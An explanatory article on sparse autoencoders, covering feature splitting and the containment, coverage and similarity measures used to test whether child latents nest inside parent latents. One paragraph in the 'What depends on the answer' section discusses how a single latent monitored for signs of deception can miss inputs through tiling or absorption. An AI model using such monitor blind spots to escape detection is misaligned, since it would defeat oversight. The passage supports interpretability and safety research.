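# Activation-set nesting as a test of sub-concept splitting in sparse autoencoders

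## Sparse autoencoders, feature splitting and the two explanations of it

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can name. At every layer, a language model represents each input token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Each number corresponds to a neuron, and single neurons are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

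The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction in activation space, a fixed pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap a little. The overlap does limited harm as long as each input contains only a few concepts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its vector should contain components for tennis, each player, England and a decisive victory, and none for the thousands of unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions from activation vectors alone, without a predefined list of concepts.

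### From an activation vector to a few latents

The units of a sparse autoencoder are its latents. For each latent, an encoder computes one number from the activation vector, the latent's activation. On a typical input nearly all of these numbers are zero, and the few latents with a positive activation "fire". A decoder holds one direction per latent. It multiplies the direction of every firing latent by that latent's activation and adds up the results, and the sum should come out close to the original vector. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues:

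$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $f(x)$ the list of latent activations and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so latent $i$ fires only when row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W_e$ matches the input strongly enough, given the latent's bias in $b_e$. The columns of $W_d$ are the decoder directions, each of length 1. The autoencoder subtracts the offset $b_d$ from $x$ before encoding and adds it back after decoding.

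Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible over a large set $X$ of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_1\Big)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$, which sets how much weight the loss gives to reducing activation relative to reducing error. If $\lambda$ were zero, nothing would keep the activations sparse, and if it were very large, the loss would be lowest when no latent fired. Neither term refers to concepts. Training gives each latent whatever direction and firing rule lower the total loss, so researchers have to check afterwards whether a person can name it.

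Sparse autoencoders in this line of work originally used an L1 penalty to keep activations sparse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK training on models up to GPT-4. This method drops the penalty, keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduces Matryoshka training, which arranges the latents in nested groups and requires each group to reconstruct the input without using the latents outside it.

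The researcher chooses the number of latents, called the dictionary width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on activation vectors with 512 entries, and Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents. Many papers call the latents "features", which confuses the learned unit with the thing in the model that it should represent. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a training method meant to reduce splitting, distinguishes the two terms and describes the ideal as a one-to-one match between latents and meaningful features.

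A latent's firing set is the set of inputs in a given corpus on which its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. Bussmann and colleagues note that the usual threshold is zero. Since a firing set consists of pieces of text, a researcher can compare latents from two different dictionaries by running both dictionaries over the same corpus.

### The base64 latent

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths and found that where a narrow dictionary had one broad latent, a wider one often had several more specific latents. They called this feature splitting. Their best-known example, from October 2023, involves base64, a way of writing arbitrary binary data as text. The language model had a single layer, and the dictionaries were tiny by later standards.

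In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. At a width of 4,096 there were three, which together appeared to fire on the same tokens, and at 16,384 there were many more. Two of the three latents at 4,096 were easy to describe, since one fired mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. Both raised the probability of largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent gave much less weight to another digit. Bricken and colleagues traced this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit suggests that the next token is not a digit.

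The remaining latent had no obvious rule, but its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, was a clue. When the researchers decoded the text on which each latent fired most strongly, the examples for this latent contained stretches of ASCII (ordinary readable characters), unlike those for the letter and digit latents.

The three base64 latents show why splitting needs careful handling, because they divide base64 in two different ways at once. Two of them separate letters from digits, which are alternatives for a given character. The third responds to strings that encode readable text, which is a property of the whole string, and such strings still consist largely of letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues found a similar complication in prose about mathematics and physics, where latents merged as well as split between a narrow dictionary and a wider one.

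They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return some idealised set of features, and that a narrow dictionary covers the same features with less specific latents. Splitting is common, but later work shows that it doesn't happen to every latent. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on two models that turn texts into vectors, and about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had matches at every larger width up to 131,072. In some hierarchies, a broad feature disappeared at one width and came back at a larger one.

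### Refinement and tiling

When a latent splits, researchers call it the parent and the latents it splits into its children. Children of the same parent are siblings. These terms express a hypothesis about how the latents are related, which has two main versions.

The first explanation is refinement, in which each child latent corresponds to a discrete sub-concept of the parent's concept. Bussmann and colleagues use punctuation as their example. A narrow dictionary has a latent for punctuation marks, and a wider one has latents for commas, periods and question marks. These are real categories, since no mark lies halfway between a comma and a question mark, and anyone sorting punctuation by hand would separate them the same way. The parent latent may be missing from the wider dictionary. Its direction then remains only as a component of each child's decoder direction, since a comma is always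 also a punctuation mark.

The other explanation is tiling, in which each child covers a region of a continuous variable and the boundaries between children mark no real division. For example, a narrow dictionary might have one latent for mentions of temperature, and a wider one might have separate latents for freezing, mild and hot. The switch from one latent to the next might happen at around 12 degrees, but the weather has no natural boundary there, and in a dictionary from another training run the switch might happen at 15.

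Continuous variables of this kind occur inside language models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, took activation vectors from Llama-3.1-8B for texts that differed mainly in a temperature, an age, a colour or a day of the week. The vectors lay along manifolds, which are smooth, curved shapes of few dimensions inside a space of many. Neighbouring points on these manifolds had similar meanings. Sparse autoencoders also divide manifolds among their latents, at least in small experiments. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. Although a circle has no separate parts, each latent came to fire on its own arc. Adding latents made the arcs shorter and slightly lowered the loss.

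In Llama, the days of the week lie on a loop, even though they have seven separate names and so look like categories. Bhalla and colleagues could move the model's output smoothly from Wednesday to Thursday.

A latent's splitting is only weak evidence for one explanation over the other, because the training objective rewards splitting in either case. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives the form of the best possible dictionary under the kind of loss given above. Broad concepts split whether or not the network stores a hierarchy, and in the limit of very large width, every separate direction in the data gets its own latent. Makelov and colleagues, whose work is described in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), drew data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions,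 so there were exactly two features to find. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents still had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalty weights.

The same survey reports a case from a trained language model, GPT-2 small, that fits neither explanation neatly. A position attribute with only two values was spread over at least ten latents. These latents fired on small, mostly separate groups of prompts, and nobody could say what the groups had in common.

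### What depends on the answer

Counting latents as concepts is valid only if the refinement explanation is true. Shi and colleagues stress that dictionary width is a setting, not a count of features. They cite a warning from the Gemma Scope team, which built a large public collection of sparse autoencoders, that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. If tiling occurs, latents could far outnumber features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which one common feature was continuous and all the others were discrete. A dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of the latents went to the continuous one. That result depends on how quickly the benefit of finer tiles shrinks. When the researchers trained real sparse autoencoders on toy shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, finer tiles stopped helping early.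 They left open which situation holds for language models.

If someone monitors a single latent for signs of, say, deception, the two explanations imply different ways it could miss some. If the latent is one category among several, the remedy is to find and monitor the latents for the other categories, which are finite in number. If it is a tile covering part of a continuous variable, an input slightly further along that variable activates a neighbouring latent instead, so it makes more sense to monitor the group's joint activity. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe another problem, which they call absorption, where a broad latent that survives splitting can stop firing on inputs that a narrower one handles. They conclude that single latents may be inherently unreliable detectors of behaviour such as bias or deception.

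Steering means changing a model's output by adding a latent's decoder direction to its activation vectors. A tile's direction is right only for one patch of the manifold, so a strong push along it moves the activation vector off the manifold to a region that normal inputs never reach. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as a reason why steering with single latents is so often weak or brittle. The problem under refinement is easier to solve. A user who wants to steer the broad concept has to find all of its children and adjust them together, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explicit hierarchy would let software do this automatically.

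### The nesting test

The nesting test first checks whether each proposed child's firing set lies almost entirely inside the parent's. It then checks whether the children's labels, which are short descriptions written by people or language models, name separate categories within the parent's concept.

Researchers have mostly worked on the half that concerns sets, perhaps because a computer can check it by counting. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a necessary condition for a parent and child, and shows that it isn't sufficient because latents with unrelated meanings can meet it. Grandien and colleagues list seven requirements for a meaningful hierarchy, which cover meaning as well as firing. An active child should come with an active parent, and an active parent often with an active child. Latents should also be interpretable, children should be more specific than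 their parent, and siblings should be similar to one another. The list doesn't require discreteness, so a latent for mild weather could in principle satisfy all seven as a child of a latent for temperature.

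## How firing sets are compared: containment, coverage and overlap

To run the set-comparison half of the nesting test, a researcher needs a corpus, a parent latent and some proposed children. The researcher first decides what counts as an input and when a latent counts as firing. These decisions deserve more attention than the counting and division that follow.

### From a corpus to counts

Whether two latents nest depends on the corpus. In a collection of recipes, a latent for butter might fire only where a latent for cooking fires, but in a general corpus it would also fire in articles about dairy prices, so the two would no longer nest. Grandien and colleagues, who study vision models, used 500,000 samples to find candidate pairs and a separate 500,000 to score them. Using separate sets is a sensible precaution, since a pair picked for its high score on one set will usually score a little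 lower on another.

The researcher also has to choose a unit for counting firings. For language models it is normally the token. Grandien and colleagues counted whole images for two models that turn each image into a single vector, and patches for a model that splits each image into 280 of them. The choice can change the result. Suppose one latent fires on the word "Wimbledon" and another on the word "racket". They never fire on the same token, so their firing sets don't nest when counted by token. If the unit is a passage, and a latent fires on a passage whenever it fires on any token in it, the racket latent's firing set may lie almost entirely inside the Wimbledon latent's. Counting by passage can also make sibling latents overlap, such as one for commas and one for question marks, because the two marks are usually separate tokens but many passages contain both.

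The usual threshold for counting a latent as firing is zero, but what that means depends on the type of autoencoder. A ReLU latent fires or stays off regardless of the others. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a TopK latent can match the input and still stay off because k others matched it better. Its firing set therefore depends on the rest of the dictionary. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned cut-off and sets anything below it to zero.

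Grandien and colleagues kept the 64 largest activations on each input and then applied a threshold of zero. Some of their autoencoders also produce positive activations outside the top 64, and it is unclear whether those mean anything. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on extracting named concepts from a vision model, instead estimated a cut-off that reproduces the sparsity of training.

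Increasing the parent's threshold can only lower containment, while increasing the child's can raise or lower it. Cao and colleagues warn that the results are extremely sensitive to such choices. One safeguard is to fix the thresholds before looking at any results, as *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) does.

The researcher runs the corpus through the dictionary, or through both dictionaries, and records which latents fire in a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each input and a column for each latent. A column's total is the size of that latent's firing set, and the number of rows with a one in both of two columns is the size of the two sets' intersection. These counts are enough to compare one parent with one child. Comparing a parent with a group of children requires the rows themselves, because pairwise counts don't determine how many inputs three children share.

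Containment is less reliable for rare latents. If a child latent fires 20 times, each firing that the parent misses lowers containment by 0.05. Grandien and colleagues discarded every latent that fired on fewer than 20 of their 500,000 samples.

### One dictionary or two

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting by comparing dictionaries of different widths. Bussmann and colleagues did the same when they drew trees of latents. They started from one latent in a narrow dictionary, looked for its children in a wider one, and repeated the search from each child in a still wider dictionary. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the whole activation vector by itself, so the parent and its children don't compete for places in the same sparse code. High containment then means that the wide dictionary has latents for parts of what one latent covered in the narrow dictionary. The wide dictionary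 may or may not still have a broad latent as well.

Cao, Grandien, Wittenmayer and their colleagues look for parent and child latents within one dictionary. High containment there means that both latents fire on the same input, which either increases the L1 penalty or uses two of the k latents allowed to fire. Training therefore favors turning the parent off where the child fires, so low containment may indicate absorption between two related concepts.

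The way candidate pairs are chosen also affects what their containment shows. Luo and colleagues trained four dictionaries together, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents, and assigned most latents in each wider dictionary to one parent in the next narrower one. They chose the parent by comparing encoder vectors, so containment was a separate measurement. Grandien and colleagues, following Wittenmayer and colleagues, selected pairs by a version of containment, so some of the containment they then measured was bound to be high. The tree-structured autoencoder of Cao and colleagues sets a child's activation to zero whenever its assigned parent is off, so containment is perfect by design and is not evidence about the language model.

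Real dictionaries don't always form a tree. Zhang and colleagues note that separately trained dictionaries need not be nested. Bussmann and colleagues found latents with several parents, but assigned each one only to its most similar parent to keep their diagrams readable. Computing union coverage from the simplified tree will therefore underestimate it for the other parents.

### Containment and its direction

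Write $S_p$ for the parent's firing set and $S_c$ for a child's. Containment is the number of inputs that the two sets share, divided by the size of the child's set. Dividing the same number by the size of the parent's set gives the reverse conditional, P(child given parent):

$$P(p \mid c) = \frac{|S_p \cap S_c|}{|S_c|}, \qquad P(c \mid p) = \frac{|S_p \cap S_c|}{|S_p|}$$

In a made-up example, a corpus has 1,000,000 tokens and the parent fires on 10,000 of them. Child A fires on 4,000 tokens, 3,900 of them inside the parent's set. Child B fires on 3,000, with 2,950 inside, and child C on 2,500, with 2,450 inside. The containments are 0.975, 0.983 and 0.98, and the reverse conditionals are 0.39, 0.295 and 0.245.

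Only containment indicates whether a child nests in its parent. If the parent is a latent for punctuation, a comma latent should fire almost only where the parent fires, but it need not cover most of the parent's firings, because punctuation includes many other marks. A low reverse conditional just means that the child is much narrower than the parent. Dividing containment by the reverse conditional gives the exact ratio of the two sizes, $|S_p| / |S_c|$.

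*When Trees Are Not Enough* gives an example from a trained dictionary in which a latent may have several parents. One child has three parents, and all three fire on more than nine tenths of the positions where the child fires, so each parent contains at least that share of the child's firings. The child is active on only 11.25%, 38.44% and 4.52% of the parents' respective firings, and the broadest parent fires about 20 times as often as the child. Someone who computed only the reverse conditional would probably have rejected this family.

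Symmetric measures have a related problem. Jaccard overlap divides the inputs that two sets share by the inputs that belong to either:

$$J(p, c) = \frac{|S_p \cap S_c|}{|S_p \cup S_c|}$$

For the parent and child A, the Jaccard overlap is 3,900 / 10,100, or 0.386. Two latents that each fire on 7,000 tokens and share 3,900 have the same Jaccard overlap, but each shares only 56% of its tokens with the other, so neither could be the other's parent. Jaccard overlap is still useful for finding duplicates, because it is close to 1 only when the two sets are nearly the same.

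The names for containment in the literature can mislead. Grandien and colleagues call it the activation implication score, and Luo and colleagues call it the parent-given-child probability. Cao and colleagues call it activation coverage, although it does not measure how much of the parent the children cover. Under this criterion, they count a pair as parent and child if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

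Luo and colleagues also report the reverse conditional, averaged over all pairs, as a measure of how relevant children are to their parents. They treat higher values as better, but the average has a ceiling that depends on the number of children. If a parent splits perfectly into $m$ children, their reverse conditionals sum to 1 and average $1/m$. Each dictionary is twice as wide as the one before, and about 20% of latents have no parent, so there are roughly 1.6 children per parent. If every parent split perfectly, the average over all pairs would be about 0.6.

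### Union coverage and multiplicity

Containment looks at one child at a time. To describe the whole group, let $U$ be the set of inputs in $S_p$ on which at least one child fires:

$$\text{union coverage} = \frac{|U|}{|S_p|}, \qquad \text{multiplicity} = \frac{\sum_c |S_p \cap S_c|}{|U|}$$

In the example, suppose exactly two of the three children fire on each of 300 parent tokens, and all three never fire together. The children's counts inside the parent add up to 9,300, which includes the 300 shared tokens twice, so at least one child fires on 9,000 tokens. Union coverage is 0.90 and multiplicity is 9,300 / 9,000, or about 1.03. This means an average of 1.03 children fire on the parent tokens where any child fires. The product of the two statistics is 0.93, which equals the sum of the three reverse conditionals, so comparing the two values is a way to check the counting.

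Union coverage is the same quantity as the refinement frequency score of Grandien and colleagues. They want it to be high but don't require it to be 1, because the parent's concept may appear in a generic form that needs no refinement, or the children may lack the right sub-concept. Each of the 1,000 uncovered tokens in the example could be either case, and the only way to tell is to read them.

Luo and colleagues check the same thing by predicting that the parent fires wherever at least one child does, then counting the inputs on which this prediction is wrong (the Hamming distance). In the example, the prediction misses 1,000 of the parent's tokens and wrongly includes at most 200 tokens outside it, so the distance is at most 1,200. This has the advantage of counting both kinds of error in a single number, but that number isn't relative to the parent's size. A parent that fires on 100 tokens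 and has no working children gets a distance of 100, which looks far better than 1,200.

Zhang and colleagues define splitting itself in terms of sets. If $\theta$ is the firing set of the broad latent and $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_r$ are those of the narrower ones, then splitting means

$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \varnothing \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

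This amounts to a partition, so containment, union coverage and multiplicity should all be near 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of overlap to sparsity, since heavily overlapping siblings would make many latents fire on the same input. Their definition doesn't specify how close "approximately" has to be, and the ratios are one way to measure it. The definition is also stricter than the one they give for a hierarchy, which only requires the narrower set to lie inside the broader one.

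Cao and colleagues found low overlap between children of the same parent in their trained tree-structured autoencoders, with rates of firing together under 3%. They conclude that the children represent different cases of the parent's concept. But at their sparsest setting, only about 6 of the two-layer version's 18,432 lower-level latents can fire on a token, so children of the same parent would seldom fire together whatever they represented.

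### Four families with high containment

The table shows the original family and three variations. In each, the parent fires on 10,000 tokens and every child has a containment of at least 0.975.

| Family | P(child given parent) | Jaccard overlap with parent | Union coverage | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-partition | 0.39, 0.295, 0.245 | 0.39, 0.29, 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Nesting without partition | 0.039, 0.030, 0.025 | 0.039, 0.029, 0.024 | 0.09 | 1.03 |
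| Overlapping cover | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.59, 0.59, 0.59 | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| Near-duplicate | 0.97, 0.015, 0.010 | 0.96, 0.015, 0.010 | 0.995 | 1.00 |

Dividing all the children's counts by ten gives an example of nesting without partition. Child A then fires on 400 tokens, 390 of them inside the parent, and each child's containment is unchanged. But together the children cover only 900 of the parent's 10,000 tokens. They could still be real sub-concepts, as latents for three rare symbols would be under a latent for punctuation, but it would be wrong to say that the parent had split into them.

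In the overlapping cover, each child fires on 6,100 tokens, 6,000 of them inside the parent, and exactly two children fire on every covered token. This happens when sub-concepts describe different aspects of the same input. The three base64 latents reported by Bricken and colleagues partly fit this pattern. Requiring a partition would rule out such a family even if every child matched a genuine category, so it is better to treat nesting and partition as separate findings.

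The near-duplicate is the most deceptive case. One child fires on 9,800 tokens, 9,700 of them inside the parent. The other two fire on 150 and 100 of the parent's remaining tokens, and no two children ever fire together. This family comes closer to a perfect partition than the original does on union coverage and multiplicity, but the parent hasn't really split. The wide dictionary has kept the broad latent in slightly altered form and added two small ones. The reverse conditionals show this immediately if the researcher checks them for each child instead of averaging them.

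### Masked cosine similarity

Several papers search for children with a measure that takes account of how strongly latents fire. Bricken and colleagues introduced it as masked cosine similarity. Treat each latent's activations over the corpus as a long list of numbers, keep only the inputs on which one of the two latents fires, and compute the cosine of the angle between the shortened lists. With $a_p(x)$ and $a_c(x)$ for the activations of parent and child, and the child's firing set as the mask, this is

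$$m_c(p, c) = \frac{\sum_{x \in S_c} a_p(x)\, a_c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x \in S_c} a_p(x)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{x \in S_c} a_c(x)^2}}$$

The original version repeats the calculation with the other latent's firing set as the mask and takes the larger result. This makes the measure symmetric, so it doesn't show which latent is the parent. Bricken and colleagues linked two latents when the value exceeded about 0.4, and used the widths of the dictionaries to determine which was the parent.

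Bussmann and colleagues made the measure directional by using only the child's mask, and raised the threshold to 0.6. They also multiplied the result by the ratio of the child's maximum activation to the parent's, hoping to give less weight to latents that barely activate. With that factor, the measure is no longer a cosine and can exceed 1 if the child's maximum is larger than the parent's.

If every positive activation is replaced with 1, the numerator becomes $|S_p \cap S_c|$, the two square roots in the denominator become $\sqrt{|S_p \cap S_c|}$ and $\sqrt{|S_c|}$, and the cosine equals the square root of containment. For these on/off values, the two measures rank a parent's candidate children in the same order, but their thresholds aren't interchangeable. A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to a containment of 0.36, and a cosine of 0.4 to 0.16.

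Containment and masked cosine similarity can differ when the cosine is computed on the real activations. Suppose a child fires at strength 10 on 100 tokens inside the parent's set and at strength 0.5 on 100 tokens outside it, and that the parent's activation is 1 wherever it fires. Containment is 0.5, since half of the child's firings are outside the parent's set. Masked cosine similarity is 0.999, because the weak firings add very little to the child's norm once they are squared. Which value is the better description depends on whether the weak firings are meaningful.

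A compromise is to weight each of the child's firings by its strength, as Wittenmayer and colleagues do:

$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{x \in S_p \cap S_c} a_c(x)}{\sum_{x \in S_c} a_c(x)}$$

In the example, this is 1,000 / 1,050, or 0.95. Wittenmayer and colleagues linked two latents when the value was at least 0.75, the lowest threshold that seemed to avoid spurious children when they inspected the results. Grandien and colleagues used the same formula but required 0.9. When they replaced it with masked cosine similarity, their comparison between types of autoencoder gave similar results, although the pairs had lower containment.

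Cao and colleagues compared four variants of masked cosine similarity, which differed in whether they used activation strengths and whether they scaled by maximum activation. They scored each variant by how many of the pairs it found also had suitably aligned decoder directions. The plain on/off version without scaling did best at every level of sparsity, and the scaled version with activation strengths did worst. This favours simple counting, but they ran the comparison on their own tree-structured autoencoders, where an on/off rule already ties each child to its parent.

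Comparing decoder directions takes less compute and doesn't require a corpus. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) matched latents this way between two GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine above 0.5, the cosine agreed well with the similarity of activations (R² = 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement). But *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the two similarities can vary independently, even when the autoencoder reconstructs its input exactly, so decoder directions can suggest which pairs to examine but can't replace firing counts.

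### Activation dominance and conditional correlation

Two latents can have perfect containment even if the parent's activation is tiny whenever the child is on. Grandien and colleagues therefore add two statistics that use activation strength. Activation dominance is the share of inputs on which the parent fires at least as strongly as the child, among those on which both fire:

$$s_{ad}(p, c) = P\big[a_p(x) \ge a_c(x) \,\big|\, x \in S_p \cap S_c\big]$$

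Inputs where the parent is off don't count, because containment already penalises them. Inputs where the child is off don't count either, because otherwise a rare child would score well just by being off most of the time.

Comparing two activations only makes sense if they are on the same scale. Doubling the length of a latent's decoder direction and halving its activations leaves the reconstruction and all the on/off counts unchanged, but may greatly change activation dominance. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* avoids this ambiguity by giving every decoder direction length 1 and rescaling the activations to match.

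Conditional correlation looks at a parent and all its children together. On every input where at least one child fires, take the parent's activation and the activation of its strongest child, and compute Spearman's rank correlation $\rho_s$ between the two lists:

$$s_{cc}(p) = \rho_s\Big(\{a_p(x)\}_{x \in D_p},\ \{\max_c a_c(x)\}_{x \in D_p}\Big)$$

Here $D_p$ is the set of those inputs. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the values. It is 1 if the parent's activation always rises when the strongest child's does, and −1 if it always falls. The calculation includes inputs where a child fires without the parent, with zero as the parent's activation.

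A five-token example shows what dominance and correlation add to containment. Suppose a parent and its only child both fire on all five tokens, so containment is 1 in each of the following cases. If the child's activations are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the parent's are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, dominance and correlation are both 1. If the two lists are swapped, dominance drops to 0 because the parent is always weaker than the child, but the correlation stays at 1 because their activations still rise together. If the child's activations are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the parent's are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, dominance is 0.6 and the correlation is −1.

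Grandien and colleagues call the last pattern a soft form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child strengthens. They don't expect a parent to dominate on every input. In one of their hierarchies, a latent for eggs sits below a latent for chickens, and a model can reasonably have higher confidence that a picture shows an egg than that a chicken laid it.

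## Why high containment can link unrelated latents

Two latents with high containment may still have unrelated meanings, and Cao and colleagues found such pairs in more than one kind of autoencoder. This can happen when the parent fires very often, when its faintest activations count as firing, or when the two latents represent different properties of the same token. Researchers can also produce high containment by selecting child latents that have it.

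### Parents that fire often

If two latents fire independently, containment equals the parent's overall firing rate. A parent that fires on 95% of tokens would therefore have a containment of about 0.95 for every latent in the dictionary, which is enough to pass the 0.9 threshold of Grandien and colleagues. The usual correction is lift, which divides the observed containment by the value expected under independence:

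$$\text{lift}(p, c) = \frac{P(p \mid c)}{P(p)}$$

A lift of 1 means no association. The lift of the 95% parent can't exceed 1.05, so its high containment clearly means very little.

Latent 3098, which Cao and colleagues found in a four-layer tree-structured autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, is a harder case. It fires on about 20% of tokens, and reading those tokens reveals no clear meaning. Its decoder direction lies close to the direction along which the activation vectors vary most. Yet most of its less frequent, interpretable child latents are perfectly contained in it.

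When the parent has a firing rate of 0.2, the highest possible lift is 1 / 0.2 = 5, and these children reach it. If the latents were independent, a child that fires 1,000 times would fire about 200 times on tokens where the parent also fires, with a standard deviation of about 13. Here all 1,000 firings are on such tokens. A lift of 5 still looks low next to the lifts possible with rarer parents, because a parent that fires on 0.1% of tokens can reach 1,000.

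Requiring a lift above 5 would exclude latent 3098, but it would also exclude every real parent that fires as often, perhaps including a broad latent for punctuation. It would also accept pairs that don't nest. For example, if a parent fires on 0.1% of tokens and contains only 5% of a child's firings, the lift is 50. Lift is also the same when parent and child are swapped, so it doesn't show which is broader.

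Frequent firing alone therefore doesn't explain the containment for latent 3098. Chance would give 0.2, but the observed value is 1, so something makes these latents fire together. They need not share a meaning for this to happen. The cause could be the autoencoder's design, which prevents a child from firing when its assigned parent is off. It could also be a shared circumstance, such as a tendency to fire in the same kind of document.

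Grandien and colleagues used a cruder safeguard. They deleted any parent with at least about 307 children, or 5% of the dictionary's 6,144 latents, because such parents are often noisy and almost always active. Without this step, the hierarchy from their TopK autoencoder was larger, but the inputs that activated each latent had less in common.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied which latents fire together in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. To deal with very frequent latents, they scored pairs by Jaccard overlap. This works for finding groups of latents that fire together, but not for finding parents much broader than their children.

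### Weak activations that count as firing

Unrelated pairs also occur when the parent is fairly specific. Latent 1343, in a two-layer autoencoder from Cao and colleagues, fires mainly on time words such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". By containment, it has at least three children. Latents 7487 and 12625 fire in more specialised versions of the same contexts, and 7487 appears to represent Monday. The third child, latent 15275, fires on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". Its containment in 1343 is perfect, but 1343 activates very weakly on those words.

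At a threshold of zero, weak and strong parent activations count equally toward containment. Suppose a parent latent has an activation of 8 on time words and 0.2 on party names. A Monday latent and a party latent then both have a containment of 1. If the parent's threshold is raised to 1, the Monday latent's containment stays at 1 and the party latent's drops to 0.

TopK selection may help explain why a time latent fires on party names at all. In this autoencoder, 26 of the 6,144 upper-level latents can fire on each token. If only 15 latents match a token well, weaker matches can fill the other 11 places. High containment can also link unrelated latents in autoencoders that aren't tree-structured. In a four-layer Matryoshka autoencoder, Cao and colleagues found a parent, latent 1605, with two children whose containment was above 0.98, but only one of the children was related to it.

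Raising the threshold removes some of these pairs, but it can also remove real children, since Grandien and colleagues found that many real parents weaken as their children strengthen. Using the same threshold for every latent is also risky. To reduce noise, Clarke and colleagues generally counted a GPT-2 latent as firing only when its activation exceeded 1.5, but that value may be faint for one latent and close to the maximum for another.

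It is safer to compute containment at several thresholds, each a percentage of the parent's maximum activation. A pair whose containment drops sharply at 2% of the maximum is much more suspect than one whose containment stays high up to 30%. A sharp drop is still only a reason to read the examples, since a parent can respond weakly to a real instance of its concept.

### Latents that describe different properties of one token

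Two latents can both fire strongly on a token without one being a narrower version of the other. GPT-2's tokenizer has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a leading space. In the model's earliest layer, Clarke and colleagues found a group of eight latents that represents both the day and the space. Seven each fire on one day of the week. The eighth, latent 8838, fires together with the day's own latent when the token has no leading space, and the two are then about equally active. Examined alone, latent 8838 looks like a second latent for Tuesday because it fires mostly on Tuesday tokens.

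Whether the Monday latent nests in latent 8838 depends on how often "Monday" appears without a leading space. This is uncommon in ordinary prose, so containment should be low. In a corpus of timetables, where the day often starts a line, containment could exceed 0.9. The seven day latents would then fire almost only when latent 8838 does, rarely fire together, and cover nearly all of its firings. Judged by the counts alone, this would be an excellent partition of a "weekday" latent into seven days, even though latent 8838 adds information about how the token is written.

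Clarke and colleagues found the same arrangement for the months of the year. In other groups, the additional latent distinguishes British from American spelling, words ending in "ist" from words ending in "ism", or "German" from "Germans".

A different corpus won't always expose the problem, as a group of latents in Gemma 2 2B shows. These latents fire on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. Latent 12257 fires by itself on "one of", while other latents respond to "some of" and "all of". Latent 12257 was active in every example that Clarke and colleagues plotted, so the "some of" latent had a containment of 1 in latent 12257, even though latent 12257's own meaning seems to be "one of" and "some of" isn't a kind of "one of". The latents work in combination, and when the "some of" and "all of" latents fire together, the phrase is typically "most of".

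Sometimes the link comes from the data more than from how the dictionary encodes a phrase. Grandien and colleagues found a parent latent that responded mainly to pictures of birds flying against an open sky. Its children included latents for birds, the moon and plants. They attribute the grouping to spurious co-occurrence. An automatic labelling method had named the parent "asheville", so the label would not have helped reveal the mistake.

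### Choosing and scoring children by the same measure

A dictionary with 24,576 latents has about 604 million ordered pairs. If a researcher keeps only the pairs with the highest containment, their high average containment reflects that selection more than any relationship between the latents.

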